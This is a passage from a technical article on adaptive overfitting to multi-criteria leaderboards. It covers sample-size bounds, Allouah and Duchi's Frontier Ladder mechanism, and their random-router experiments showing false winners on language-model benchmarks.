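For a small constant error, the number of records needed for k submissions depends on m as follows:

- For any fixed number of criteria, it is of order log k, with a constant that can grow exponentially with m.
- Once m is at least a constant multiple of log k, it is of order √k, the same as for arbitrary adaptive queries.

Between these two cases, the number of records required grows exponentially with m until it reaches √k. With few criteria, n records allow a number of submissions exponential in n, but with many criteria they allow only about n².

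The √k lower bound on sample size holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing power. It relies on an unconditional theorem of Steinke and Ullman, which applies only when records are very long. When they are shorter, private multiplicative weights may need far fewer than √k records.

The computational limit also applies to leaderboards with enough criteria, because the conversion takes little computing time. If an efficient leaderboard of this kind stayed accurate for many more than n² submissions, it would give an efficient way to answer that many arbitrary queries, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. The balanced attack of Nissim and colleagues also works through this conversion, but it needs a stronger assumption.

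The constants again make the theorem far from practical. With a margin of 1/48, the conversion multiplies the error by 96, so Steinke and Ullman's theorem applies only to leaderboards with a guaranteed error below about half a percentage point. For 1,000 records, the general construction would need about 220 criteria to produce enough profiles for their published attack.

If users can rank models by any single criterion but cannot combine criteria, the frontier capacity is only 1 + m·⌊1/γ⌋, so the required sample reaches the order of √k only when the number of criteria is comparable to k.

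### Reporting only the winner

Allouah and Duchi proved that the √k requirement remains even if a leaderboard publishes no scores and only names a model that is approximately the best for the requested weighting.

The analyst makes two submissions with the same profile, one containing the query and the other containing a constant, such as 1/2, in its place. All earlier models are clearly worse under the requested weighting, so the leaderboard must return one of these two, and the result shows whether the query's true value is above or below the constant. The analyst repeats this with new profiles and constants to find the value by binary search. For a fixed accuracy, each query takes a constant number of comparisons.

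With one criterion, decisions alone reveal much less. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a self-modifying AI system see only which modifications passed a test on a reused sample. By allowing for every possible history of decisions, they could guarantee, with any chosen probability below 1, that every adopted modification was a real improvement.

### The Frontier Ladder

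Allouah and Duchi's own mechanism, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a list of profiles. At the start, the list contains a single profile with a risk of 1 on every criterion. For each submission, the mechanism takes these steps:

1. It computes the model's average loss on the sample for each criterion.
2. It finds the weighting under which this profile improves most on the best profile in the list.
3. It compares the improvement with a threshold of α/20, adding random noise to the comparison.
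4. If the improvement is too small, it leaves the list unchanged. Otherwise it adds Gaussian noise to each of the m risks and puts the noisy profile on the list.
5. It returns the lowest weighted risk in the list under the weighting that the analyst requested.

Step 2 has to consider every weighting, including ones nobody has requested yet. Suppose a model with profile (0, 1) is on the list, and a model with profile (1, 0) arrives with a request to rank by the first criterion. The new model is as bad as possible on that criterion, so a rule that checked only the requested weighting would discard it. If the next user asks to rank by the second criterion, the leaderboard's answer will be wrong by 1, because the discarded model is perfect on that criterion.

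Every profile that joins the list beats the earlier ones by at least α/40 under some weighting, so the frontier capacity M at that margin limits the list's length. As in the randomised Ladder, only the additions use much of the privacy budget. The mechanism therefore needs about √(mM)/α² + log k/α² records, up to logarithmic factors. When M is larger than k, a better mechanism ignores the geometry and answers each request with the lowest weighted risk on the sample, plus noise. It needs about √k records for a constant error. Together, the two mechanisms match the lower bounds above, apart from constants in the exponent and logarithmic factors.

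The mechanism can also publish its whole list, so users can compute the answer for any weighting themselves. This needs no more data than answering one request per round, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The Frontier Ladder's guarantee is better than that of adding noise to every answer only once the number of submissions exceeds the known bound on the length of the list. With α = 0.1, this bound is 401ᵐ for m criteria, which is about 160,000 for two criteria and 10¹³ for five.

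Apart from scoring the model, step 2 takes the most computation. When users may choose any weighting, linear programming solves it efficiently, with one constraint for each profile on the list, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler and faster mechanism could keep comparisons useful at realistic sample sizes.

### Attacks with random routers

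Allouah and Duchi also ran a version of the majority-vote attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, are collections of standard tests. The other two are LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models that anyone can download.

1. The attacker uses a separate part of the data to choose two good models that tend to fail on different prompts. For HELM Capabilities, these were Grok 4 and o3.
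2. The attacker generates thousands of random routers. A router uses a coin toss for each prompt to decide which of the two models answers it.
3. The attacker submits the routers and keeps those that the feedback shows to be good.
4. The final router sends each prompt to the model that most of the kept routers chose.

The archives contained each model's score on each prompt, so the researchers could score any router without running a model. Only the final router depended on earlier feedback.

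They compared two kinds of feedback. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's average score only if it is a new record, and the attacker keeps the routers that set records. Under Pareto feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker then keeps the published routers whose average score is above the midpoint between the two models' average scores.

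For each benchmark, the researchers randomly split the remaining data 250 times into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a held-out part about twice as large. The table gives the 90th percentile of the score gap, which is the largest difference at any point in a run between the best published average and the best average on held-out data. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

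| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused records | Submissions | Score gap in points, Pareto | Score gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
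| Average | | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out data in any trial. With Pareto feedback on HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank against 68 real models was 1.3 on the reused part of the data and 5.7 on the held-out part.

Pareto feedback reveals far more routers than scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback published the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial, or 40% of those tried, because with ten tasks a random router often does better than each earlier one on at least one task. Scalar feedback published a random router's score in at most two of the 250 trials. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback published an average of about two routers per trial, and Pareto feedback published between 500 and 1,800.

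The attacker needs the published profiles of both chosen models to compute the midpoint. With Pareto feedback, it had both in 93.2%, 88.4%, 99.2% and 100% of trials. These percentages equal the false-winner rates in the table, so the attack seems to have produced a false winner nearly every time it had both profiles.

Scalar feedback also produced many false winners, although it revealed very little. This is probably because the best of thousands of random routers gets an inflated score on a small sample even without adaptation. On 204 records, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence of the effect of extra criteria. At the 90th percentile, the gap was 2.5 to 8.5 points larger with Pareto feedback, and the 95% confidence interval for this difference was above zero on all four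 benchmarks.

In a further test, the leaderboard published a router only if it beat every earlier submission by more than a set margin. The router had to do this under at least one weighting of the criteria for Pareto feedback, and on the average score for scalar feedback. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% for Pareto feedback and 8.4% for scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced it further, but eventually the leaderboard withheld real improvements and its published scores became less accurate.

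All of these leaderboards published exact sample scores, so the experiments don't test the Frontier Ladder or any other mechanism that adds noise. In every case, the number of submissions was also well below n², which is about 1.1 million for 1,064 records.

### Ordinary model development

Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks establish a vulnerability but do not show how often it affects ordinary model development. Developers do not build language models by submitting thousands of routers that choose at random. Hugging Face, the company behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, counts a little over 11,000 models evaluated there since 2023, about a third as many as a single simulated attacker submitted. But the false-winner rate under Pareto feedback rose quickly with the first submissions and then levelled off, so a smaller attack could also have succeeded.

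Their results weaken one explanation of why reusing test data has done so little harm on ImageNet and Kaggle, that developers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best. When there are many rankings, a developer who follows this rule can still respond to a very large number of chance results. The other explanations, such as the similarity of models' mistakes, may still apply to leaderboards with several criteria. To test whether they do, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models, then check whether the gains persist on new data.

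Leaderboards that collect new data for every comparison avoid the problem of reusing one sample. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) present an algorithm for arenas, where users vote on pairs of answers. It chooses which models to compare next and on which criterion, and stops when it can identify, with a chosen probability, all the models that no other model beats on every criterion. It needs new votes for each model it ranks, which a benchmark with a fixed test set cannot provide.
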